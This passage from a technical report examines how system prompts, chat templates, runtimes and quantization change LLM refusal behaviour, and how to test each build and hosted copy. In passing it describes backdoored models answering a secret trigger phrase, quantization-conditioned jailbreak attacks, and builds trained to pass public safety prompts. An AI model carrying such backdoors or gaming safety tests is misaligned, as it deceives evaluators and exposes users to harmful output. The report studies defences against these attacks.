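The model may have instructions before the user types anything. An application can supply a system prompt, and a chat template can insert a default one, often as simple as "You are a helpful assistant".

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, asked whether such text makes a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just more willing to refuse. They borrowed two measures from signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to separate a person's accuracy from their bias. If H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F is the share of safe ones, then

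$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that it refuses more of everything.

Across 13 models, the wording of the system prompt affected c much more than d′. Average c was 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering, and it shifted in the same direction for all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, typical of these results, switching from the answering prompt to the refusing one would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote these prompts for the experiment, so the numbers don't directly measure any runtime's defaults. They also tested the three proprietary models on only about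 30 requests each.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) contains an independent example. A safety-oriented system prompt raised one model's refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 59.0% to 78.5%, and its refusals of safe ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. By the formulas above, d′ rises only slightly, from about 1.3 to 1.5, while c falls from about 0.44 to −0.04. An evaluator who looked only at the unsafe prompts would have concluded that the model had become much safer.

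The effects of safety instructions in different places don't always add up either. Fogel and colleagues put protective text in the system prompt, the template or both. Llama-3.1-70B refused 56% of 100 jailbreak prompts with no protective text, 73% with it in the system prompt, 70% with it in the template and 63% with it in both. With only 100 prompts, some of this variation is noise, but a tester can't assume that an extra safeguard makes a model refuse more.

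### What a test report has to fix

Someone who wants to repeat a safety test needs at least the following:

- The exact weight file, identified by its cryptographic hash (a fingerprint computed from the file's contents), since a name like Q4_K_M is not enough.
- The full text of the chat template, where it came from (the file, the runtime or the tester), and any options or dates passed to it.
- The full system prompt. If there was none, the report should specify whether the tester omitted it or sent an empty one, since a template can treat the two differently. *RefusalBench* (2026) makes this distinction in its test design.
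- The runtime's name and version, its launch settings, the hardware, and how many requests it processed at once.
- The format of the KV cache, including the type of 8-bit or 4-bit number and how many values share a scale.
- The temperature, top-p and every other sampler setting, including any penalty for repetition, along with the random seeds, the number of replies per prompt and the limit on reply length.
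- Anything that edits the model's input or output, such as a filter, a tool-call reader or a component that restricts which tokens the model can choose.
- The test prompts, the judge model with its instructions, and the rule for scoring partial or incoherent replies.

*Evaluation Cards* treats temperature and reply length as the minimum set of settings for ordinary benchmarks. Both could have been the same in the vLLM run with 218 successful tool calls and the one with about 1,000. Others can reproduce the failure because the engineer recorded vLLM's version and the exact revision of the model's files. For hard cases, the engineer recommends saving the sequence of tokens that reached the model. This sequence reflects the combined effect of the template, the system prompt, the date and the tokenizer, so two testers can compare their sequences before they argue about their scores.

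## How aviation software rules treat compiled code and converted models

Aviation regulators face a similar problem, because engineers review one version of a program and the aircraft runs another that a tool made from it. Since 1992, the main standard for aircraft software has included a rule on when evidence about the reviewed version is enough. Regulators are now working out equivalent rules for machine learning.

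### Source code and object code

Programmers write source code, which is text that people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out. One line of source code may become many instructions, and the compiler's version and settings affect which ones.

DO-178C, the current standard for aircraft software, assigns software to levels according to how serious a failure would be, with Level A the most critical. Testers derive tests from the software's written requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. They may measure this on the source code, but section 6.4.4.2b adds a condition for Level A. Morton explains in *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9* that if the compiler or another tool generates code that engineers can't trace directly to the source, they must verify that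 code separately. The 1992 version, DO-178B, had the same requirement but left it out of its summary tables. DO-178C lists it explicitly, partly because some companies had resisted it.

The standard example is an array-bounds check. Suppose a program stores ten altitude readings, numbered 0 to 9, and one line of source code fetches reading number *i*. The compiler may insert an instruction that jumps to an error routine if *i* is below 0 or above 9. This branch doesn't appear in the source, so tests that exercise every source line might never reach it. An engineer has to find the inserted check and confirm, by review, analysis or testing, that it examines the right variable and uses the right limits. If the upper limit were 10, the program could read past the end of the array. The tests don't have to trigger the check, and Morton notes that it's better if the program's design makes that impossible.

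### Evidence that carries over from the source

In 2002, the Certification Authorities Software Team, a group of regulators, published CAST-12, a position paper on tracing object code to source code. One method it accepted was a manual review of the complete program. Engineers compared the source with a readable listing of the object code, identified everything the compiler had added, and checked that the additions worked correctly. The certification authority then examined the results and some samples. LDRA's *Object code verification* describes CAST-12 as "now defunct", and Rapita Systems notes that it is no longer publicly available, but the requirement remains in force through DO-178C.

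Reviewing a whole program this way is slow, so companies more often study a sample. They write code containing every kind of construct in the real application, such as loops and nested routines, and compile it with the same compiler and settings. They then examine the object code to see which constructs cause the compiler to add code. The certification authority must agree to the choice of constructs, and the company must confirm at the end that the sample represented the finished software. The company can then apply evidence from the source code to the object code, with extra checks only where the compiler is known to add code.

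This evidence is narrow. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016) covers one compiler, identified by an exact version string that includes the build date, running on Windows and producing code for one type of PowerPC processor. According to Morton, people often cite the cost of repeating such a study as a reason not to update a compiler, even when the old one has known problems. The method also assumes that a compiler translates a construct the same way wherever it appears, which may not be true.

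Studying a quantization tool once probably wouldn't be enough to let safety tests of the original model carry over to every build the tool makes. A compiler's additions are mostly local, so a sample can reveal them, but rounding changes almost every weight, so there is no short list of additions to inspect. Kaya also found that the effect varies between models.

### EASA's trained model and inference model

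The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper sets out what EASA expects to require from companies seeking approval, but it is not yet binding regulation. The paper may change, since *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving toward requirements for specific domains.

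EASA distinguishes the trained model, which exists in the training software, from the inference model, which runs on the aircraft. To produce the inference model, the company applying for approval (the applicant) converts the trained model to a suitable format, may optimize it, and then builds it into software or hardware. The table summarizes the objectives most relevant to a quantized copy and EASA's guidance for moving an approved model to a new inference platform.

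| Objective | What the applicant has to do | If only the inference platform changes |
|---|---|---|
| LM-06 | Document any optimization that may affect behaviour, such as pruning or quantization, and assess its effect | No change expected |
| LM-09 | Measure the trained model's performance on the test data | No change expected |
| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion and optimization after training, check its effect, and record the tools and hardware it needs | Applies |
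| IMP-06 | Verify that these steps have not harmed the properties the model should keep | Applies |
| IMP-07 | Assess differences between the training platform and the one used for verification | Applies |
| IMP-08 | Measure the inference model's performance on the test data and explain any difference | Applies |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | Verify that the inference model copes with small input changes and adverse conditions | Applies |
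| IMP-11 | Test the model against its requirements on the target platform and in its subsystem | Applies |

EASA places quantization under its training objectives (LM) rather than its implementation objectives (IMP). It allows optimizations at the implementation stage only if they leave the model's behaviour and performance unchanged, within tolerances the applicant has set. An optimization with a larger effect goes back to the training stage, so that verification of the trained model covers it. EASA lists the choice of arithmetic, such as fixed-point numbers, among acceptable implementation changes, so a change of number format can belong to either stage, depending on how much it affects the model.

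"No change expected" means the applicant can reuse evidence from the earlier approval. When only the platform changes, this label covers LM-01 through LM-15, while IMP-01 through IMP-11 all apply again. For a language model, the closest equivalent is moving the same weights to a different runtime or processor. The entry for LM-06 presumably holds only if the new platform can use the existing quantization. If the platform needed fewer bits and this changed the model's behaviour, the model would have to go back to the training stage under EASA's rule on optimizations.

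EASA also has detailed rules for applicants who use an off-the-shelf model trained by someone else. They distinguish models that the applicant still has to convert from those supplied with an inference model already verified on some platform. IMP-06 through IMP-11 apply in both cases, so the applicant has to measure the final version even if the supplier has tested it. For LM-06, the applicant can rely on the supplier's documentation if it is good enough, and otherwise has to do its own assessment of the quantization. A file with no record of how quantization affected its behaviour would presumably not qualify.

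### Measuring whether a conversion preserved the model

Engineers call the goal of making the model on the aircraft behave like the trained one "semantics preservation". Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, describe it as the main implementation objective of ARP6983, a draft aviation standard for machine learning. They also warn that deployment tools may quantize some calculations on the fly, so a model can change during deployment even if nobody chose to make a quantized copy.

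Researchers at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, have worked out a way to test for this. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, start with the trained model's margin for error. Let f be the correct answers, f̂₁ the trained model's predictions and f̂₂ the predictions on the aircraft's computer. If no prediction changes by more than ε, the mean absolute error (MAE) satisfies

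$$\mathrm{MAE}(f, \hat{f}_2) \le \mathrm{MAE}(f, \hat{f}_1) + \varepsilon$$

They applied this to a neural network that estimates a helicopter's weight from flight data. The trained model's mean absolute error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, so the conversion could change predictions by up to 0.017 without breaking the requirement. They repeated the calculation for seven other metrics. The strictest margin was 0.008, from the metric that measures how much of the variation in weight the model explains. They then ran the model in several number formats on 4,288 samples.

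| Number format | Largest change in a prediction | Within the 0.008 margin? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an avionics processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

FP16 passed and BF16 failed, although both use 16 bits, because FP16 devotes 11 bits to precision and BF16 only 8. As with language models, the bit count alone didn't predict the result. When a version fails this test, the engineers can't rely on the trained model's result and have to measure that version's accuracy directly. The version may still meet its accuracy requirement, because the margin assumes the worst case.

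Conveniently, the method doesn't need correct answers to compare the two models, only the same inputs. But it checks only the sampled inputs, and the researchers suggest that future work could prove the margin holds or bound the probability of exceeding it.

For a chat model, the same reasoning can guarantee that a single token stays the same. If rounding changes every token's score by at most ε, and the highest-scoring token leads by more than 2ε, greedy decoding will still choose it. However, most replies from Kaya's 8-bit builds diverged from the original model's at some point, so requiring identical text would reject even builds whose rate of harmful replies barely changed. A useful tolerance would have to apply to a rate, such as the share of harmful requests refused.

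Some engineers do require a compiled model to give exactly the same results as the trained one. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) compared a trained weight estimator with nine builds of it, made for two avionics processors with several compilers and settings. Eight builds matched the trained model's output exactly on every test input. The ninth didn't, because its compiler used an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding step instead of two. Turning on the compiler's strict arithmetic setting fixed the mismatch.

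Because the required outputs were identical, the researchers could reuse the trained model's accuracy result for the deployed version. The model's average error was 1.9% of the helicopter's maximum takeoff weight, against a limit of 3%. They also stored the weights as a separately managed data file, with a checksum that the aircraft's computer verifies at startup.

Four of the matching builds used 16-bit integers. The researchers presumably compared these with a trained model that already used the same integer arithmetic, since rounding a model normally changes at least some outputs. A similar standard would rule out an ordinary Q4_K_M copy of a 16-bit model. A language model whose reference checkpoint is already 4-bit, such as gpt-oss, could in principle meet it, but only if the runtime also did its arithmetic the same way.

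### A standard still in draft

EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both expect to draw on a forthcoming industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, has worked on these issues since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. At the time, SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

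Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the first version is limited to levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for the most critical software, levels A and B. They explain that engineers can't establish how closely the implemented model matches the trained one by checking individual components, and have to check after integrating the model into the larger system. Similarly, a language model's behaviour depends on its template and runtime as well as its weights.

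The FAA is concerned that the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the deployed model. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error and sensitivity to small input changes, then give evidence that the deployed system meets them. The same concern applies to a quantized file, because a careful record of how someone made it would not show whether it still refuses harmful requests.

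### Where the analogy fails

A compiler is supposed to preserve the meaning of the source code, so an unintended change in what the program does is usually a fault in the compiler or the code. Quantization deliberately replaces the weights with less precise ones, so a Q4_K_M build may refuse fewer harmful requests than the original even when llama.cpp has worked as intended. This makes DO-178C's rule for object code a weaker precedent than LM-06, which assumes that quantization may change behaviour.

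Aviation also has written requirements to test against. The newer helicopter model takes 14 flight measurements, each with a known range, and has a numerical limit on its average error. A chat model accepts almost any text. Someone would also have to decide how far a copy's refusal rate may fall before anyone could calculate a margin like the one for the weight estimator. EASA asks applicants to identify and deactivate unused functions in off-the-shelf models, which is hard to imagine for a general-purpose chat model. Code coverage doesn't help much either, because a single test can exercise every neuron in a network, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out.

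An aircraft system has an applicant who answers to the regulator for the finished product. If the applicant changes the processor, the regulator can ask for the implementation tests to be repeated. With an open-weight model, the developer, the volunteer who quantized it, the author of the runtime and the user may have no contact with one another. There may be no one among them who has both the reference results and control over the final configuration, and no one has to repeat a test when the runtime is updated.

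These rules also mainly address mistakes. EASA's learning assurance aims to find and correct errors so that a model meets its requirements. The agency also asks for tests with adversarial inputs and discusses information security separately, as will a EUROCAE report still in draft. But the objectives described here largely assume that the applicant wants the model to work. A hostile trainer could supply a trained model that passes every test and an inference model that responds to a secret phrase. The checksum on the weights would show only that the file had not changed since the checksum was computed.

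Testing the inference model would still catch cruder attacks. The jailbreak attack by Egashira and colleagues needed no secret phrase, so a safety test under the equivalent of IMP-08 would have exposed it.

In aviation, a test of the original doesn't count for the converted version by default. The applicant has to identify the conversion and show that it preserved the relevant property, or else test the converted version. For refusals in a quantized chat model, testing the converted version is the realistic option because no method can yet prove that quantization preserved them. Much of the original evidence remains useful, including the test prompts and the reference checkpoint's results, which provide a baseline. Testers still have to measure the quantized model's refusal rate by running that build with the template, runtime and settings that people will use.

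## Designing a test for every distributed build

If nobody can infer a build's refusal rate from the original model's, the obvious answer is to test each build before people run it. In their 2024 paper on quantization-conditioned attacks, Egashira and colleagues advised users to evaluate quantized models before deploying them, and asked hubs such as Hugging Face to check whether models uploaded at full precision turn malicious once quantized. They wrote that popular hubs did no such testing at the time. Kadadekar and Kaya, who studied ordinary builds, also concluded that testers should measure each build's safety directly.

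### Who would run the test

The developer has the original model and usually a set of safety prompts, but doesn't see most builds that volunteers make. The quantizer already has the original and quantized versions on disk, so comparing them is easy, although a hostile quantizer could lie about the result. A hub has every file and can test them all the same way.

Only the user knows the final template, runtime and settings. But a laptop that can run a Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.1-8B often can't run the 16-bit original alongside it. Developers could help by publishing the original's result for each prompt, so the user only has to run the build. Kaya released per-prompt labels but withheld the replies because some contained harmful content.

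*Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) comes close to hub-wide testing. Patodiya tested 305 builds from Ollama's official library, covering every eligible build in 15 model lines, on 15 easy programming tasks each. Seven builds were practically useless. On a longer test of 164 tasks, six solved none and the seventh solved six. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit builds of models with at most 4 billion weights. Patodiya downloaded five of them again two months later, and the library was still serving the same files. None of the registries Patodiya examined documented any functional testing.

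The median build took 30 seconds to generate its output on one consumer graphics card, not counting the download. These tasks measure whether a build can write code, not whether it refuses requests, but at this speed a hub could plausibly test every file it distributes.

### The procedure

A paired test of refusals has six steps:

1. Fix the configuration: the prompts, chat template, runtime, sampler settings and judge model. Write down in advance what result would count as a failure.
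2. Run the reference checkpoint and the build on the same prompts in that configuration. Kaya sent prompts to llama.cpp as token numbers, so that both runtimes in the study processed exactly the same input.
3. Label each reply as a refusal or not, without telling the judge which version wrote it.
4. Count the prompts whose label changed, separately in each direction. Let *b* be the number that only the original refused and *c* the number that only the build refused.
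5. Use McNemar's test to check whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would explain.
6. Repeat the comparison with an 8-bit build as a control.

With *n* prompts, the shift in the refusal rate is (c − b)/n. Prompts with the same label under both versions don't affect the difference, so McNemar's test ignores them. It treats each changed label as a coin toss, equally likely to go either way. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives the exact version of the test as

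$$p = \min\{1,\; 2\Pr[\mathrm{Binomial}(b+c, \tfrac{1}{2}) \le \min(b,c)]\}$$

The p-value is the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the changed labels did. If ten labels change and eight of them are lost refusals, p is 0.11, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. If nine of the ten are lost refusals, p is 0.02.

### Why the configuration has to stay fixed

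Almost any change in how a model runs will change some of its outputs. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured how many outputs change. They used two models, with 9 and 27 billion weights, that choose one option from a fixed list, such as one of 77 categories for a customer's message. Each comparison covered the same 2,400 decisions.

| What differed between the two runs | Changed decisions, 9-billion model | Changed decisions, 27-billion model |
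|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp restarted, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| vLLM restarted, 4-bit NVFP4 build | 20 | 22 |
| Another runtime (llama.cpp), 16-bit | 6 | 16 |
| Batches of 8 instead of 1, 16-bit | 8 | 15 |
| Q8_0 instead of 16-bit, both in llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
| Q4_K_M instead of 16-bit, both in llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |

Restarting the same 4-bit build in vLLM with identical settings changed almost as many decisions as 8-bit quantization did. A tester who runs the original in one runtime and an 8-bit build in another could therefore blame quantization for changes it didn't cause. The problem is smaller for 4-bit builds, at least when the runtime supports the model properly.

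Accuracy scores hid most of these changes. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, the 27-billion-parameter model's Q4_K_M build lost a net six correct answers, but 436 of its decisions got worse and nearly as many got better. These models don't write replies or refuse requests, so the numbers don't apply directly to chat models, whose longer outputs have more chances to diverge.

### What the 8-bit control adds

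The 8-bit control mainly checks the setup. McNemar's test doesn't require it, because the test already allows for label changes that cancel out. An 8-bit build goes through the same conversion, template and runtime as a 4-bit build, but its rounding steps are roughly one-sixteenth the size. If it also shows a large shift, the cause is probably something other than rounding, such as a wrong template.

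The control also shows roughly how many label changes are meaningless for a particular model and judge. Kaya's 8-bit builds changed 3% to 10% of labels without a significant overall shift, while the standard 4-bit builds changed 8% to 18.5% in the same test. A tester with only the 4-bit results might count all of those changes as damage.

An 8-bit build can still be harmful, since Egashira and colleagues' attack also worked at 8 bits. A tester who doesn't trust the trainer should therefore treat a bad result from the 8-bit control as a finding about the model, and compare both builds with the original.

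### How many prompts

The number of prompts depends on how many labels change and how small a shift the tester wants to detect. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real shift of a given size. If ψ is the share of labels that change and δ is the net shift, the standard approximation for 80% power at the 5% level is

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

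where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. Suppose that 15% of labels change and the tester wants to detect a net shift of 5 points. Then n is about 470. In a typical run about 70 labels would change, 47 in one direction and 23 in the other, which gives a p of about 0.006. With 70 changes, any split at least as uneven as 44 to 26 would be significant. The exact test is slightly stricter than this approximation, so a careful tester would add a few dozen prompts.

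The table gives the number of prompts for other cases, rounded up to the next ten.

| Labels that change | To detect a 3-point shift | 5-point shift | 10-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 320 | 80 |
| 15% | 1,310 | 470 | 120 |
| 20% | 1,750 | 630 | 160 |

Testing both versions on the same prompts, known as pairing, saves a lot of work. If the tester gave each version different prompts, detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090 prompts per version. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses the same test and explains that pairing controls for the difficulty of each item.

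Many published comparisons are much smaller than this. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compares builds on 67 tool-use tasks in Polish. Between the 8-bit and 4-bit builds of one model, 12 results changed, 8 in one direction and 4 in the other. A comparison of this size can't distinguish that net shift of 6 points from chance (p = 0.39). Kadadekar used 468 safety prompts per build, but only some of them tested refusals and jailbreaks, while others covered truthfulness and bias.

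Realistic sampler settings again raise the number of prompts needed. When Kaya ran the same 16-bit weights twice at a temperature of 0.7, the labels disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Between a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run, the labels disagreed on 18.1% and 19.4%. At 19% disagreement, the tester needs about 600 prompts to detect a 5-point shift, or several replies to each prompt.

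The prompts also have to include harmless requests. Otherwise a build that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

### Fifty-four configurations

Suppose a model has nine popular builds, which people run on three runtimes with two chat templates. That makes 9 × 3 × 2 = 54 configurations. Running 470 prompts on each configuration produces about 25,000 replies. The original must also run once with each combination of runtime and template, and these six runs bring the total to about 28,000 replies. Adding XSTest's 250 safe prompts to all 60 runs would produce another 15,000.

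In Kadadekar's study, generating and judging about 24,000 safety replies and a similar number of multiple-choice answers took around 50 GPU-hours. At that rate, one run of 470 prompts takes about an hour, and all 60 runs take roughly 60 hours. Kadadekar rented a graphics card for the 7-billion-weight models at $0.77 an hour, so the whole matrix would cost less than $50 for a small model and considerably more for larger ones. The work is also feasible without renting anything, since Kaya's entire study took about 108 hours on one Mac with 16 GB of memory.

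A tester can reduce the number of configurations further by changing one thing at a time. Testing nine builds in a standard configuration, then one of those builds in each of the two other runtimes and once with the other template, takes 12 configurations instead of 54. This would miss problems that arise only from a particular combination, such as one build with one template. Such problems are a real concern because effects on refusal don't always add up, as Fogel and colleagues found with protective text.

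### False alarms across many builds

At the 5% significance level, a build that is no different from the original has up to a 5% chance of producing a false alarm. If none of the 54 configurations differed, a tester would expect up to 2.7 false alarms. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one would be as high as 94%.

Kaya handled this problem with Holm's correction. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/54, the next with 0.05/53, and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below. But a single shifted build would then need a p-value below about 0.0009 to be flagged, and detecting a 5-point shift with 80% power would take about 1,030 prompts, more than twice as many as before.

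In a safety test, missed shifts are arguably a bigger worry than false alarms. A false alarm takes someone an hour to retest, while a missed shift puts a worse model on people's computers. A more practical approach is to test each of the 54 configurations at the uncorrected 5% level, then use new prompts to retest any that fail. A false alarm would rarely repeat in the same direction. However, if each round has an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point shift, both rounds would detect it only about 64% of the time, so the second round should use more prompts than the first.

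### Showing that a build has not changed

A non-significant result doesn't show that a build is as safe as the original, since no difference will be significant if the test is small enough. To claim that the build is as safe, a tester needs an equivalence margin, the largest shift that still counts as no meaningful change. Kaya used 5 points in either direction and called a build equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for its shift lay entirely inside the margin.

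With 470 prompts and 15% of labels changing, this interval extends about 2.9 points on each side of the measured shift, so a build passes only if its measured shift is smaller than about 2.1 points. A build with no true shift would pass about 75% of the time, and raising this to 80% takes about 515 prompts. Kadadekar also treated small changes as acceptable but did not run a formal equivalence test for each build.

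The outcome can depend on who labels the replies. Using the judge model's labels, Kaya found that the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B was equivalent to the original when the start of the reply was forced, with an interval from −3.0 to +3.0 points. Kaya's own labels, which covered only a sample of the pairs, gave an interval from −9.1 to +10.7, too wide to show either equivalence or a difference.

A five-point margin is also fairly generous for a model that seldom complies with harmful requests. If the original refuses 98% of them and the build refuses 93%, the build complies three and a half times as often. A one-point margin would be more reassuring, but testing for it would take nearly 13,000 prompts if 15% of labels change. There is no agreed standard margin, and statistics alone can't determine one because the choice depends on how harmful the extra replies would be.

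### Screening to save effort

A tester could use a smaller test to decide which builds need the full one. Patodiya's programming tasks would identify broken files. A build that can't produce coherent text doesn't need 470 safety prompts, and the judge tends to misgrade its output. The tasks also revealed that two community files had no chat template. These files solved 5 and 6 of the 15 tasks with the runtime's generic template, and 13 and 15 with the right one.

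Builds that work well but refuse less are harder to find. Kadadekar proposed a screen for these, the Refusal Template Stability Index. ("Template" here means the stock wording of a refusal, not the chat template.) The idea is that a model with intact refusals tends to open them in the same few ways. The index compares four features of the original's refusals and the build's:

- the share that begin with the most common opening
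- the number of different openings, relative to the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread across those openings
- the average length of a refusal

The score is a weighted sum of the changes,

$$\mathrm{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i(\Delta f_i)$$

where Δf_i is the change in feature i, φ_i rescales the size of that change to between 0 and 1, and w_i is larger for features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 means low risk, and a score of 0.40 or more means high risk. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43. The share of its refusals that began with the most common opening was 33.5 percentage points lower than the original's, and its refusals were 68 tokens longer on average.

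In Kadadekar's study, ten of the 45 quantized builds kept most of their quality while their refusal rates fell by at least 10 points. Nine of the ten also met the stricter quality limit. All ten scored above 0.10. Another 23 builds scored below 0.10 and could, in principle, have skipped the full test.

This result is weaker than it sounds because Kadadekar set the weights and cutoffs using the same 45 builds. Recalculating the weights with one build left out at a time gave the same counts, but this check kept the same features and cutoffs and left in the other builds of the same model. The index caught all ten dangerous builds, but with so few, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught goes down to 72%. Kadadekar says anyone using the index on other models or software should recalibrate it.

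A much simpler rule, fully testing every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K file, would have done nearly as well as the index. All ten dangerous builds were of those types, so the rule would have caught them all and let 22 of the 45 builds skip the test. Choosing which builds to test this way requires no generated replies. But the rule comes from looking at the same data, so it has the same weakness as the index. It would also miss the shifts that Kaya found in standard 4-bit builds from mlx-lm.

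The index also needs refusals from both versions, so the tester must first run harmful prompts through the original and the build. It mostly saves the work of judging the replies. It can fail badly if a build stops refusing, because it then has no refusal openings to compare. When Kadadekar applied it to published jailbreak replies from two unrelated models, one of which had refused none of 100 requests, the score was 0.0, or low risk, with a warning about missing data. Kadadekar rightly treats this result as insufficient data, and an automated screen should send any such build straight to the full test.

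### What the test can miss

This kind of test will almost never detect behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger, such as the three-word phrase that Zhan and colleagues used. Adding more prompts wouldn't help unless one of them happened to contain the trigger. The test can also miss rare behaviour that needs no trigger. If a build produces no harmful replies to 470 prompts, its true rate of harmful replies to similar prompts could still be as high as 0.6%.

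A test result covers only the kinds of request in its prompt set. Kadadekar's prompts, for example, did not cover privacy leaks or attempts to extract hidden instructions. Al Hakim and colleagues' Arabic results show how much an English-only test can miss. If the prompts are public, a malicious quantizer could train the build to pass them, so a hub would need to keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly.

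A test result also stops applying when someone replaces the file. During Patodiya's study, Ollama's library re-published one build between the first screen and a later check. Delangue (2026), the head of Hugging Face, counted about 9,700 new public GGUF models on the site in April. At roughly ten files per repository, that is about 97,000 new files a month. Testing each file in one configuration would take about 97,000 GPU-hours, or $75,000 a month at Kadadekar's prices, and probably several times that once larger models are included.

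### Do a few builds account for most use?

A company the size of Hugging Face could conceivably pay to test every build, but that may be unnecessary. If most people run a few popular files, a hub could protect most users by testing those thoroughly. The available data partly supports that premise about usage.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports on a scan of 175,108 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Q4_K_M appeared on 48% of them, and 4-bit formats made up 72% of all quantizations observed. This is good evidence about which type of build to test first, but Q4_K_M files exist for thousands of models, and two Q4_K_M files of the same model can differ.

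Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, counted the models on exposed servers every day for a year. They found 26,087 model names, and the ten most common made up 34% of all observations. One of the ten only converts text into numbers for search, so the nine chat models account for about 30%. A hub could test nine files in a day. But the remaining 70% is spread widely, and the median name was visible on only 18 days of the year.

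Neither scan covers ordinary laptops, which outsiders normally can't reach. The most common model in Xu and colleagues' data has only 135 million weights, and they suggest that people set up some of these servers and then left them alone.

Download counts cover more people but are less precise. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 2,875 models account for 49.6% of all downloads from Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2026) gives the same percentage for the 200 most downloaded models, so one of the two counts is presumably a mistake. Both include models of every kind and don't separate the builds within a repository. Downloads also differ from use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out that bots, automated software tests and repeated downloads inflate the numbers, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it on many servers counts only once. The hubs could work out which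 files matter most, since their servers send out each one.

Testing the most popular models would be cheap. Covering the reference checkpoint, a Q8_0 build and a Q4_K_M build of 1,000 small chat models would take about 3,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $2,300. It seems reasonable for a hub to start with these, then test popular AWQ, GPTQ and low-bit files, which have the worst record so far. This would do little for someone who downloads an obscure fine-tuned model from an unknown account, where an attack is most plausible. The hub could at least state on the download pages for those files that nobody has tested them.

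## Checking a copy served by a third-party host

Someone who uses an open model through a company's website or API has no file to test. The company picks the build, chat template and runtime, and usually returns only text. It also has a financial reason to pick a heavily quantized build. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to tell from the replies alone whether a host is running the model it advertises.

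### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this check as a standard statistical problem. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the host and to a local copy of the published weights, using the same sampler settings. The auditor then tests whether both sets of replies could have come from the same probability distribution. Comparing single replies wouldn't work, because at a temperature of 1 a model rarely writes the same thing twice.

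To measure how far apart the two sets are, they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{z,z' \sim P}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}_{z,z' \sim Q}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim P,\,z' \sim Q}[k(z,z')]$$

P is the distribution of replies from the reference weights, and Q is the distribution of replies from the host. Each z is a reply together with its prompt, and 𝔼 means the average over random draws. The function k measures how similar two replies are by counting the positions where they have the same token. It is zero if the replies answer different prompts.

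The formula adds the average similarity between two reference replies to that between two host replies, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference reply and a host reply. Suppose two reference replies match at 6 positions on average, as do two host replies, but a reference reply and a host reply match at only 4. The MMD is then 6 + 6 − 2 × 4 = 4. If the host were running the reference weights, all three averages would be equal and the MMD would be zero.

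An estimate from a limited number of replies will rarely be exactly zero, so the auditor has to know how large it could get by chance. A permutation test provides this:

1. Compute the MMD between the reference replies and the host replies.
2. Pool all the replies and randomly shuffle the labels "reference" and "host" among them.
3. Compute the MMD again using the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
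5. Take as the p-value the share of shuffled results that are at least as large as the original one.

If both sets come from one distribution, the labels mean nothing, and the original MMD should look like a typical shuffled one.
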